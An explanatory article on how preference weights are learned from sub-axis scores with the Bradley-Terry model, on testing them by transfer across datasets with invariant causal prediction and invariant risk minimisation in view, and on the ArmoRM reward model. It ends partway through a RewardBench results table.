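# Testing whether learned preference weights reflect real preferences by moving them across datasets

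## Preference data, sub-axis scores and learned weights

Companies that build AI chat assistants train them partly on people's choices between responses. Someone writes a prompt, language models produce two or more responses to it, and a judge marks the one it prefers. A preference dataset is a large collection of these prompts, responses and choices. Some datasets also contain rankings, ratings or written critiques. Pairwise choices remain common, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they are simple and fit easily into statistical models of choice.

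When a judge chooses between two responses, the choice alone doesn't show the reason for it. A judge who picks response A may have liked its accuracy, its layout or its greater length. To infer the reasons, researchers score each response on several sub-axes, which are single named aspects such as correctness, clarity or verbosity, and then estimate how much each score adds to the predicted overall preference. Each estimate is a weight. Weights are attractive because they are easy to interpret. A large weight on correctness and a small one on length seem to show what people value, but they may be an accident of one dataset. A natural check is to test the weights on other datasets. How much this check can show depends on where the choices come from and how the weights are fitted.

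### Who labels the pairs

Paid annotators produced HH-RLHF, one of the first general-purpose preference datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with models from the AI company Anthropic and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. When the team first vetted its workforce, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia used more than 6,400 annotators, assigned three to five to each sample, and gave them detailed written guidelines. They kept the three annotations that agreed most and discarded the sample if those three still differed widely.

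Other judges are users who vote. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types any prompt and sees responses from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either response, call a tie or mark both as bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard. By April 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*, instead used votes from a site that wasn't built to collect preference data, extracting preferences between replies from the up- and down-votes on the discussion site Reddit. The dataset contains 385,000 preferences in 18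 subject areas, ranging from cooking to legal advice, according to Stanford's description.

The third kind of judge is a language model. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts with four responses each and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparing the scores gives preference pairs. Cui and colleagues chose a model as judge because human feedback is expensive and hard to scale up. However, Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models whose training made them resemble it.

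A preference label answers a particular question under particular conditions, whoever does the labelling. In the larger part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response. In the rest, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* response. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A low weight on correctness in such data could mean that the workers did not care about correctness or that they could not recognise it.

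### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers collect all this mainly to train reward models. A reward model gives each response a number meant to predict how much people would prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training assistants, developers gather preferences, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses get higher numbers. The reward model is used in place of human judges, who could not read every response that training produces. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

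Turning choices into numbers takes a model of choice, and the usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers A to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 for response A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

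The model gives a probability that one response is preferred to another, because judges often disagree about which is better. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons they checked. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports an agreement rate of about 73% among OpenAI's training labellers.

Training then searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the computer subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score, applies the logistic function to the difference, and takes the negative logarithm of the result as the penalty. The penalty is large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)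 puts it, and logistic regression is among the best-understood statistical methods.

The model still makes strong assumptions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, that only differences in that number matter, and that it makes no difference who the annotator was. Real data often violate these assumptions, according to the guide. *From Approximation to Emergence* is less critical, treating the model as a local approximation that doesn't require human values to be literally a single number. The assumption about annotators affects weights most directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many annotators does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on how the researchers sampled the annotators and combined their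 judgments. If half the annotators like long responses and half dislike them, a pooled model may find that length hardly matters, even though it matters to every annotator.

### From one score to a weighted sum

An ordinary reward model is a large neural network, and its score comes without an explanation. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists what goes into that one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and even the interface. A decomposed model pulls some of these apart. It replaces the single score with a weighted sum,

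$$r(A) = w_1 s_1(A) + w_2 s_2(A) + \dots + w_k s_k(A)$$

where $s_1(A)$ is the score of response A on the first sub-axis, $w_1$ is the weight of that sub-axis, and so on for all $k$ of them. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j w_j \left(s_j(A) - s_j(B)\right)}}$$

The sub-axis scores are now fixed inputs, and the weights are the only thing left to learn.

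In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a model of this form. They began with 13 sub-axes that they thought might lie behind human judgements, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, relevance, sufficient detail, bias and excessive length. For each sub-axis, they wrote a prompt asking a language model to rate a reply from 1 to 10 and output only the number. The language model is therefore the scorer, the person or model that assigns the sub-axis scores. They tried two scorers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL. They also added the length of the reply as a fourteenth sub-axis.

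Some sub-axes are named after a flaw, but a higher score on them means less of that flaw. A 10 on "too-long" means the reply is *not* too long, and a 10 on "biased" means it has no bias. A positive weight on "too-long" therefore means that judges tended to choose replies the scorer found acceptably short.

Next, Go and colleagues standardised the scores on each sub-axis to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data. Otherwise, a weight on length in words and a weight on a 1-to-10 rating would be in different units, and comparing their sizes would not show relative importance. They then subtracted one response's 14 scores from the other's in every pair and fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from the differences. They included a regularisation term, which pulls weights towards zero by penalising large ones. They set its strength by cross-validation, repeatedly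 holding back a fifth of the training data and checking predictions on it.

The procedure produces 14 coefficients, one per sub-axis. Go and colleagues repeated it on 20,000 examples from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from SHP with the same sub-axes and nearly the same prompts, which gives two sets of weights over the same list of qualities. For comparison, they also trained a conventional reward model, starting from the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL.

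The human choices affect only the weights, while the feature scores come from GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, for instance, the "factuality" weight is partly a weight on confidence. Go and colleagues describe a coefficient as showing a feature's importance "for predicting human preference judgements", and the regression is evidence only of that predictive importance.

Later models vary this approach. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives a reward model structured features as well as the text itself. ArmoRM (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*) sets its weights separately for each prompt.

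### One comparison by hand

Suppose someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn. Response A is accurate but long and somewhat tangled. Response B is short and easy to follow but gets a detail wrong. The scores and weights below are invented. In the imagined training data, correctness has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, clarity has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and length has a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 100 words.

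| Sub-axis | Raw score, A | Raw score, B | Standardised, A | Standardised, B | Difference (A − B) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | 6 | 9 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Length | 250 words | 150 words | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.62, so the model predicts that roughly six in ten judges would choose A. Clarity has a modest weight but a big effect here because the two responses differ so much on it.

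If every weight were half as large, the sum would be 0.25 and the probability about 0.56, so the model would still pick A, but by a smaller margin. If instead the weight on length were −0.3 and the other two kept their original values, the sum would be −0.1 and the probability about 0.48, so the model would pick B.

### What can change, and what can happen to the weights

Transfer means learning weights on one dataset, annotator group or task and using them on another without refitting. The most obvious kind is transfer to a dataset with new prompts and responses, such as from HH-RLHF's chats to SHP's Reddit threads.

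Learned weights can be tested across annotator groups by keeping the material the same and changing who judges it. The Preference Dissection data suit this well. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), they contain 5,240 examples from Chatbot Arena with preference labels from humans and from 32 language models, plus annotations on 29 properties. A group can be as small as one person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) includes a comparison that tests whether a reward function fitted to one user predicts another user's choices.

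When the assistant's task changes, for example from general conversation to code, the judges' instructions may change too. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues told the code annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed established style, which the annotators of general prompts had no reason to think about.

Real datasets usually differ in several ways at once. In the same collection, judgements on multilingual prompts cluster around a tie, while those on general, scientific and code prompts peak at a clear preference for one response or the other. Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations without deciding between them. A different contractor supplied the multilingual annotators, and the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

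To see how the weights change, a researcher fits a second set on the new data, using the same sub-axes, and compares it with the first. A weight can stay at about its old value. It can shrink towards zero, either because the new judges care less about that sub-axis or because their choices are more random, in which case all the weights shrink together. It can also flip sign, so that a quality that counted in a response's favour in one dataset counts against it in the other. A flip may reflect a difference in taste or a label artefact, a pattern that exists only because of how someone produced the labels. The autumn-leaves example shows why the predictions need a separate check. Halving all the weights changes none of the predicted winners, but flipping the sign of a single weight can change the winner.

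The judging rule is the way judges turn the qualities of a response into an overall preference. The claim under test is that learned weights reflect this rule if they keep their signs and relative sizes on another dataset, annotator group or task, and reflect the data they came from if they shrink toward zero or flip sign.

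## The argument from stable weights to real preferences

A learned weight can be "real" in three senses. In the predictive sense, it is real if it helps predict new choices. A positive weight on length is real in this sense if longer responses also tend to win in comparisons that the researcher didn't use for fitting. In the descriptive sense, a weight is real if it matches the judging rule, so that judges give credit for length in about the proportion to correctness and clarity that the fitted weights imply. In the causal sense, a weight is real if changing that quality of a response would change the choices. Padding a response with extra words, while leaving everything else alone, would then win it more votes.

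A weight can easily be real in one of these senses but not another. Suppose judges care only about detail, and detailed responses are usually longer. If nobody scored detail, the model will put a positive weight on length, and that weight will predict well wherever length and detail go together. But padding a response without adding detail would not make the judges prefer it. A weight can also be causal without describing the judge's rule. A judge might compare two responses on correctness and look at clarity only to break a tie. Correcting an error would change this judge's choices, but the judge never trades correctness against clarity, so the ratio of the two weights doesn't describe how the judge decides.

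Which sense of "real" matters depends on how the weight is used. A weight that only predicts judges' choices may be enough for ranking existing responses. But training an assistant on a reward model changes the responses, and such a weight can then reward padding that no judge wanted.

### The argument

The case for testing weights by transfer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Judges who share a judging rule give the same relative weight to each quality wherever they apply it.
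2. A label artefact comes from the way someone made a particular dataset, so it changes or disappears in another dataset.
3. Stable weights are therefore evidence for a judging rule, and unstable weights are evidence against one.

The first premise is about relative weights because choice noise can shrink or stretch all the weights together. The conclusion uses "real" in the descriptive sense. Both premises have exceptions. A real preference may vary with the setting, which would make its weight unstable. An artefact may also recur across datasets and produce a stable weight. Weights can also move for purely statistical reasons, such as overlap between two sub-axes, even when the judging rule doesn't change.

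### Preferences that depend on the setting

A sensible person may want strict correctness from a computer program and warmth from a condolence letter. These preferences are coherent, but no single set of weights fits both tasks. A model can allow for this by letting the weights depend on the prompt, and then the link between prompts and weights should stay stable, rather than the weights themselves. Weights can also differ between groups. If doctors and patients weight the clarity of medical answers differently, weights learned from doctors will fail to predict patients' preferences, even though both sets may reflect real preferences.

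Psychologists object, more radically, that people often have no settled preference before someone asks. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different answers. In one, run in a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

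A change of weights explains the reversals. Earlier experiments found that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while the prices they gave depended mainly on the amounts of money. Slovic and his colleagues proposed that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, as payoffs are when the answer is a price. When they replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

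In another experiment, respondents considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives. The more important attribute seems to weigh more heavily when people choose than when they match values. Slovic counts rating scales as a form of matching, so the same annotators might give correctness more weight in pairwise choices than in ratings. This is uncertain because, in the early gambling studies, ratings of attractiveness resembled choices more than prices.

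Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, controlled for them, and still found reversals. Others eventually succeeded, but in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Constructed preferences can still be very regular, as when 87% of a group shares a pattern. But their weights depend on how people are asked, so the weights might transfer well between two datasets of pairwise choices and fail on ratings from the same people. A successful transfer between pairwise datasets supports a claim about how people choose between pairs, which is narrower than a claim about what they value.

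*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the people who label AI responses have settled preferences by looking for annotators who contradicted themselves in two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

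In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real view. For example, someone rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, where the person could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. All 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so the result doesn't imply that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

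Non-attitudes do limited damage to a transfer test, because judges who choose at random only add choice noise, which leaves the relative weights roughly intact. Systematic inconsistency does more damage. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. But if inconsistent annotators do lean in a particular direction, two datasets could yield different weights just because one has more of these annotators.

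Consistency is also limited evidence of a shared preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency, so repeating the questions will not reveal the difference. A weight on "helpfulness" could likewise stay the same across two groups who mean different things by the word.

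This suggests keeping the judges, instructions and response format fixed, so that none of them can cause a change in the weights. But the more two datasets have in common, the more easily the same artefact can affect both.

### Artefacts that several datasets share

The same artefact can appear in many datasets if they share its cause. If judges everywhere mistake length for effort, length will get a positive weight in many datasets. The scorer can also be a shared cause. Go and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to score both HH-RLHF and SHP, so any flaw in its "factuality" scores could affect both sets of weights.

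Some misleading correlations appear in many datasets because they are common in the world. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine training a computer to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the computer learns to label green scenes as cows and fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one collection stand on grass, and 90% in a collection from another country. The background would predict the label well in both, and would do so again in a third collection of pastures. Photographs of cows on beaches would expose the mistake. Likewise, a weight on length that really reflects a preference for detail may stay positive across datasets until someone tests it on long responses with little detail, or short responses with a lot.

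### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians have a formal argument similar to the transfer argument, with explicit conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use data from several "environments", such as different experimental conditions, to try to identify which measured variables directly cause a target variable. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes and nothing else, its relation to the target should be the same in every environment, provided that nothing has interfered with the target itself.

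Their procedure goes through every possible subset of the variables, including the empty one:

1. For a subset $S$, fit a regression that predicts the target from the variables in $S$.
2. Test whether one equation, $Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$, fits every environment $e$. The coefficients $\gamma$ must be the same throughout and zero for variables outside $S$. The errors $\varepsilon^e$ must have the same distribution throughout and be independent of the variables in $S$.
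3. Reject the subset if the test fails at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

Writing $\hat{S}$ for the reported variables and $S^*$ for the true causes, the guarantee is

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes. This is because the test wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time. Whenever the true set survives, a variable outside it cannot appear in every surviving subset, so the procedure cannot report it. In 100 simulated settings, Peters and colleagues found that their method's error rate stayed at or below 5%, while the error rate of every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. Because the procedure is so cautious, it may report only some of the causes, or none.

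An ordinary transfer test of weights is much less strict than invariant causal prediction. It checks whether the weights for one list of sub-axes stay the same across datasets, which amounts to finding one subset that passes. Suppose the weights are stable for correctness and length, and equally stable for correctness and detail. A researcher who tried only the first list would conclude that length matters. Invariant causal prediction would select only correctness, because length and detail can each replace the other.

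The guarantee also depends on assumptions that preference data can easily violate. Environments may differ in any way except in the process that turns causes into the target. For preferences, this means that datasets may have different prompts and responses but must have the same judging rule. The method therefore assumes the first premise of the transfer argument, which new annotators or new instructions may break. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variables affect both the target and its causes, and that errors have the same distribution in every environment, though paid crowdworkers and Reddit voters may well differ in how randomly they choose. Finally, if the model leaves out a sub-axis that judges care about, the remaining weights can shift between datasets even though the judges behave identically.

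When the assumptions fail, often no subset passes the test, and the procedure returns nothing. Peters and colleagues regard this outcome as safe because it produces no false claim. Unstable weights could therefore mean that the judging rule changed, that the list of sub-axes is incomplete, or that the weights were artefacts all along.

Stability is weak evidence when the environments are alike. With only one environment, the procedure never identifies any causes. If several environments are identical and the variables follow a joint normal distribution, every subset passes the test with its own perfectly stable coefficients. Each additional environment that differs can rule out some of these subsets. Intervening separately on every variable other than the target is sufficient to find all the causes. The equivalent for preferences would be a collection of datasets, one with only length altered,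 another with only clarity altered, and so on.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about splitting a dataset at random. Both halves follow the same distribution, so they do not count as diverse environments. Agreement between the weights from random halves shows that the sample was big enough to estimate them, but weights that reflect an artefact would agree just as well. Two batches from the same annotators working to the same guidelines are only a slightly better test.

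A published comment, *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), notes that causal discovery is difficult to validate with the data at hand. In one application, to yeast genes, Peters and colleagues got around this by comparing the causes their method identified with gene-deletion experiments they had held back. The closest equivalent for preferences is to edit one quality of a response, hold the others as steady as possible, and ask judges to choose again.

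### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables. Often the input is raw text or an image, and nobody knows in advance which features to use. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation to learn the features as well. They motivate it with a small example that also shows how misleading stable weights can be. A variable $X_1$ causes a target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

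$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and environments differ only in $\sigma^2$. In terms of preferences, let $X_1$ be a quality that the judge cares about, $Y$ the strength of the judge's preference, and $X_2$ a clarity score that the judge fills in afterwards and inflates for the favoured response. Predicting $Y$ from both variables gives a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the cause, $X_1$, and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the effect, $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues use variances of 10 and 20 for training. The row for 0.1 gives the weights from the same formulas in an environment with much less noise.

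| Variance $\sigma^2$ | Weight on $X_1$ (cause), both included | Weight on $X_2$ (effect), both included | Weight on $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |

The weight on the effect hardly changes between the two training environments, while the weight on the true cause falls by almost half. A researcher with only these two datasets might well keep the clarity score and discard the quality that drives the choices. Data from the quieter environment reveal the mistake. The weight on $X_1$ is the same in every environment only when the model leaves out $X_2$.

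Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same weights are best in every environment. It chooses a feature map $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and weights $w$ on those features:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

$R^e$ is the average prediction error in environment $e$. The condition on the right requires that refitting the weights could not lower the error in any single environment. In a decomposed preference model, the sub-axis scores replace $\Phi$, but the researcher fixes them beforehand.

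The objective includes prediction error because invariance is easy to get without it. A model with no features is perfectly invariant but nearly useless. Similarly, a sub-axis unrelated to the choices will have a stable weight of about zero in every dataset.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that even useful, stable weights can rest on the wrong features. They assume that some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others shifts between environments. When everything is linear, with some degenerate exceptions, invariant risk minimization discards all the shifting features if there are more training environments than shifting features. If there are not, its best solution uses some of the shifting features. That solution also predicts better on the training environments than the intended one, so low training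 error does not rule out the problem.

This result relies on the fact that a feature can have the same weight in two datasets even if it behaves differently in them. Suppose a feature averages $+m$ when the label is positive and $-m$ when it is negative, with variance $v$ in both cases. The best weight on it is $2m/v$. If $m = 1$ and $v = 2$ in one dataset, and $m = 2$ and $v = 4$ in another, the weight is 1 in both. In a third dataset with $m = -1$ and $v = 2$, the weight is −1. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with enough shifting features, one can nearly always combine them into a mixture whose weight is the same in every training environment.

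Sub-axes such as clarity are less exposed to this than learned features, because nobody searched for a mixture that would make their weights match across datasets. They become more exposed if a researcher tries many lists of sub-axes and keeps the one with the most stable weights. If five features shift between datasets, the linear result requires at least six datasets, and Go and colleagues had two. But Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in their own experiments.

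The problem is worse when the features are complicated functions of the input, as they are in a neural network. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data and so looks invariant. On sufficiently different data, it relies on the shifting features and gets almost every prediction wrong where their relation to the label has reversed.

### How far a result should change one's mind

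The argument still has some force if its premises hold only most of the time. Its strength depends on how likely a real weight is to stay stable and how likely an artefact is to do so. As an invented example, suppose a researcher thinks a weight is equally likely to reflect the judging rule or to be an artefact. Suppose also that real weights stay stable with probability 0.8 and artefacts with probability 0.3.

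In a set of 200 such weights, 100 real and 100 artefacts, about 80 of the real ones and 30 of the artefacts would be stable, so a stable weight would have a probability of 80/110, or about 73%, of being real. Of the 90 unstable weights, about 20 would be real, which gives a probability of 20/90, or about 22%. A stable result multiplies the odds that a weight is real by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and an unstable result multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

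The probability that a stable weight reflects a real preference also depends on how many weights do to begin with. If only one in ten does, a stable result raises the probability from 10% to about 23%.

The choice of datasets changes both probabilities. The next table keeps the even odds and varies the comparison, again with invented numbers.

| Comparison | Real weight is stable | Artefact is stable | Probability real after a stable result | Probability real after an unstable result |
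|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% | 22% |
| Similar annotators, same scorer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Different annotators and instructions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 43% |

Stable weights are almost no evidence of real preferences when the datasets are similar, because an artefact would probably have survived the move too. Changing both the annotators and the instructions makes unstable weights hard to interpret, since real preferences may have changed with them. The most informative comparison changes the likely sources of artefacts but keeps the annotators and their task the same.

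Further datasets help only if they give an artefact a new chance to fail. With the original numbers, a second stable result on an independent dataset raises the probability that the weight reflects a real preference from 73% to about 88%. But if the artefact comes from a scorer that the researcher uses every time, and it stayed stable in the first transfer, it will probably stay stable in the next, as a real weight would. The extra dataset then leaves the probability close to 73%.

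## ArmoRM and other reward models that weight several objectives

Go and colleagues fitted one set of weights to each dataset and applied it to every prompt. ArmoRM, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, pools its datasets and calculates new weights for each prompt. Wang and colleagues built it so that developers could see what goes into a score. They argue that a developer who could see that 60% of a response's score came from its length could correct this. They also hoped that people could check whether the model reaches decisions in a similar way to humans, which would require its weights to be real in the descriptive sense.

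Training has two stages. The first produces a scorer for 19 sub-axes, which Wang and colleagues call objectives, and the second produces the weights.

### Nineteen scores from one network

ArmoRM uses Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues started from a version that already worked as a Bradley-Terry reward model. They removed its output layer and froze the rest, so that further training could not change it. The frozen network turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a long list of numbers, $h(x, y)$. A new linear layer $W$ turns this list into 19 scores, and a regression chooses $W$ so that the scores come as close as possible to the ratings $s$ in existing datasets:

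$$\min_W \sum_{(x, y, s)} \lVert W^\top h(x, y) - s \rVert^2$$

Eight datasets supplied the ratings.

| Dataset | Examples | Sub-axes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
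| Prometheus | 200,000 | overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a language-model judge's rating |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following |

HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, so Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. Two sub-axes with the same range can still have very different spreads, so the sizes of ArmoRM's weights are a poorer guide to relative importance than those of Go and colleagues, who standardised each score.

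No training response is rated on all 19 of ArmoRM's objectives. A HelpSteer response, for example, is rated on five, and the regression ignores the other fourteen for that response. ArmoRM therefore learns nearly every score from responses to a single dataset's prompts. Its code-readability ratings come only from CodeUltraFeedback, yet it scores every response for code readability, including poems and recipes.

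### The verbosity correction

Most of the 19 scores tend to rise with verbosity. A weighted sum with no negative weights would inherit this bias, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$s'_j = s_j - \lambda_j s_{\text{verb}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_j \text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}_D(s'_j, s_{\text{verb}}) = 0$$

Here $s_{\text{verb}}$ is ArmoRM's prediction of a HelpSteer verbosity rating, not a word count. The reference dataset $D$ is UltraFeedback, and the correlation is Spearman's rank correlation.

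An invented example shows how the correction depends on the reference data. It uses the ordinary Pearson correlation, for which $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the two scores multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. Suppose that on UltraFeedback the helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the verbosity score has one of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.5. Then $\lambda_j$ is 0.5 × 0.2/0.1, or 1, and the corrected helpfulness score has no correlation with verbosity. Suppose a second dataset has the same standard deviations but a correlation of only 0.2. With $\lambda_j$ still at 1, subtracting the verbosity score gives the corrected score a correlation of about −0.29 with verbosity. This overcorrection turns the slight advantage that long responses had on helpfulness into a disadvantage.

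### The gating network

The second stage trains the gating network, or gate, a small network that reads the prompt and outputs the weights to use for it. Its input is $h(x)$, the frozen network's representation of the prompt without a response. Three hidden layers of 1,024 units each turn this into 19 numbers $z_j(x)$, and a softmax function turns those into weights:

$$w_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

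The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, a restriction that can hide sign flips. The final score is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_j w_j(x)\, s'_j(x, y)$$

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. For any one prompt, ArmoRM's score is therefore an ordinary weighted sum.

Verbosity is the only objective on which a higher score can lower a response's final score. Substituting the correction into the final score and collecting terms gives the original verbosity score a coefficient of $w_{\text{verb}}(x) - \sum_j \lambda_j w_j(x)$, which is negative whenever the subtracted sum exceeds the gate's weight on verbosity.

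Wang and colleagues trained the gate on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry model, keeping everything else frozen:

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \left(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}}\right)}}$$

The scaling factor $\beta$ is necessary because the weights add up to 1 and the ratings lie between 0 and 1, which keeps differences in $R$ small. It started at 100, and training then adjusted it along with the gate.

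The pairs, about a million in total, came from ten preference datasets. UltraFeedback supplied 340,000, Prometheus 2 supplied 200,000, HH-RLHF 157,000 and SHP 93,000. The rest came from HelpSteer and smaller collections, including some on code, mathematics and safety. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs, or roughly ten passes through the data.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench is a benchmark of prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher. The overall result is an average over four main categories and a fifth, "Prior Sets", which counts half as much. Wang and colleagues reported 89.0 for ArmoRM in 2024, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. The published version of their paper also includes an ablation, in which they measured the gate's effect by replacing it with a single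 set of learned weights for all prompts.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry starting model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
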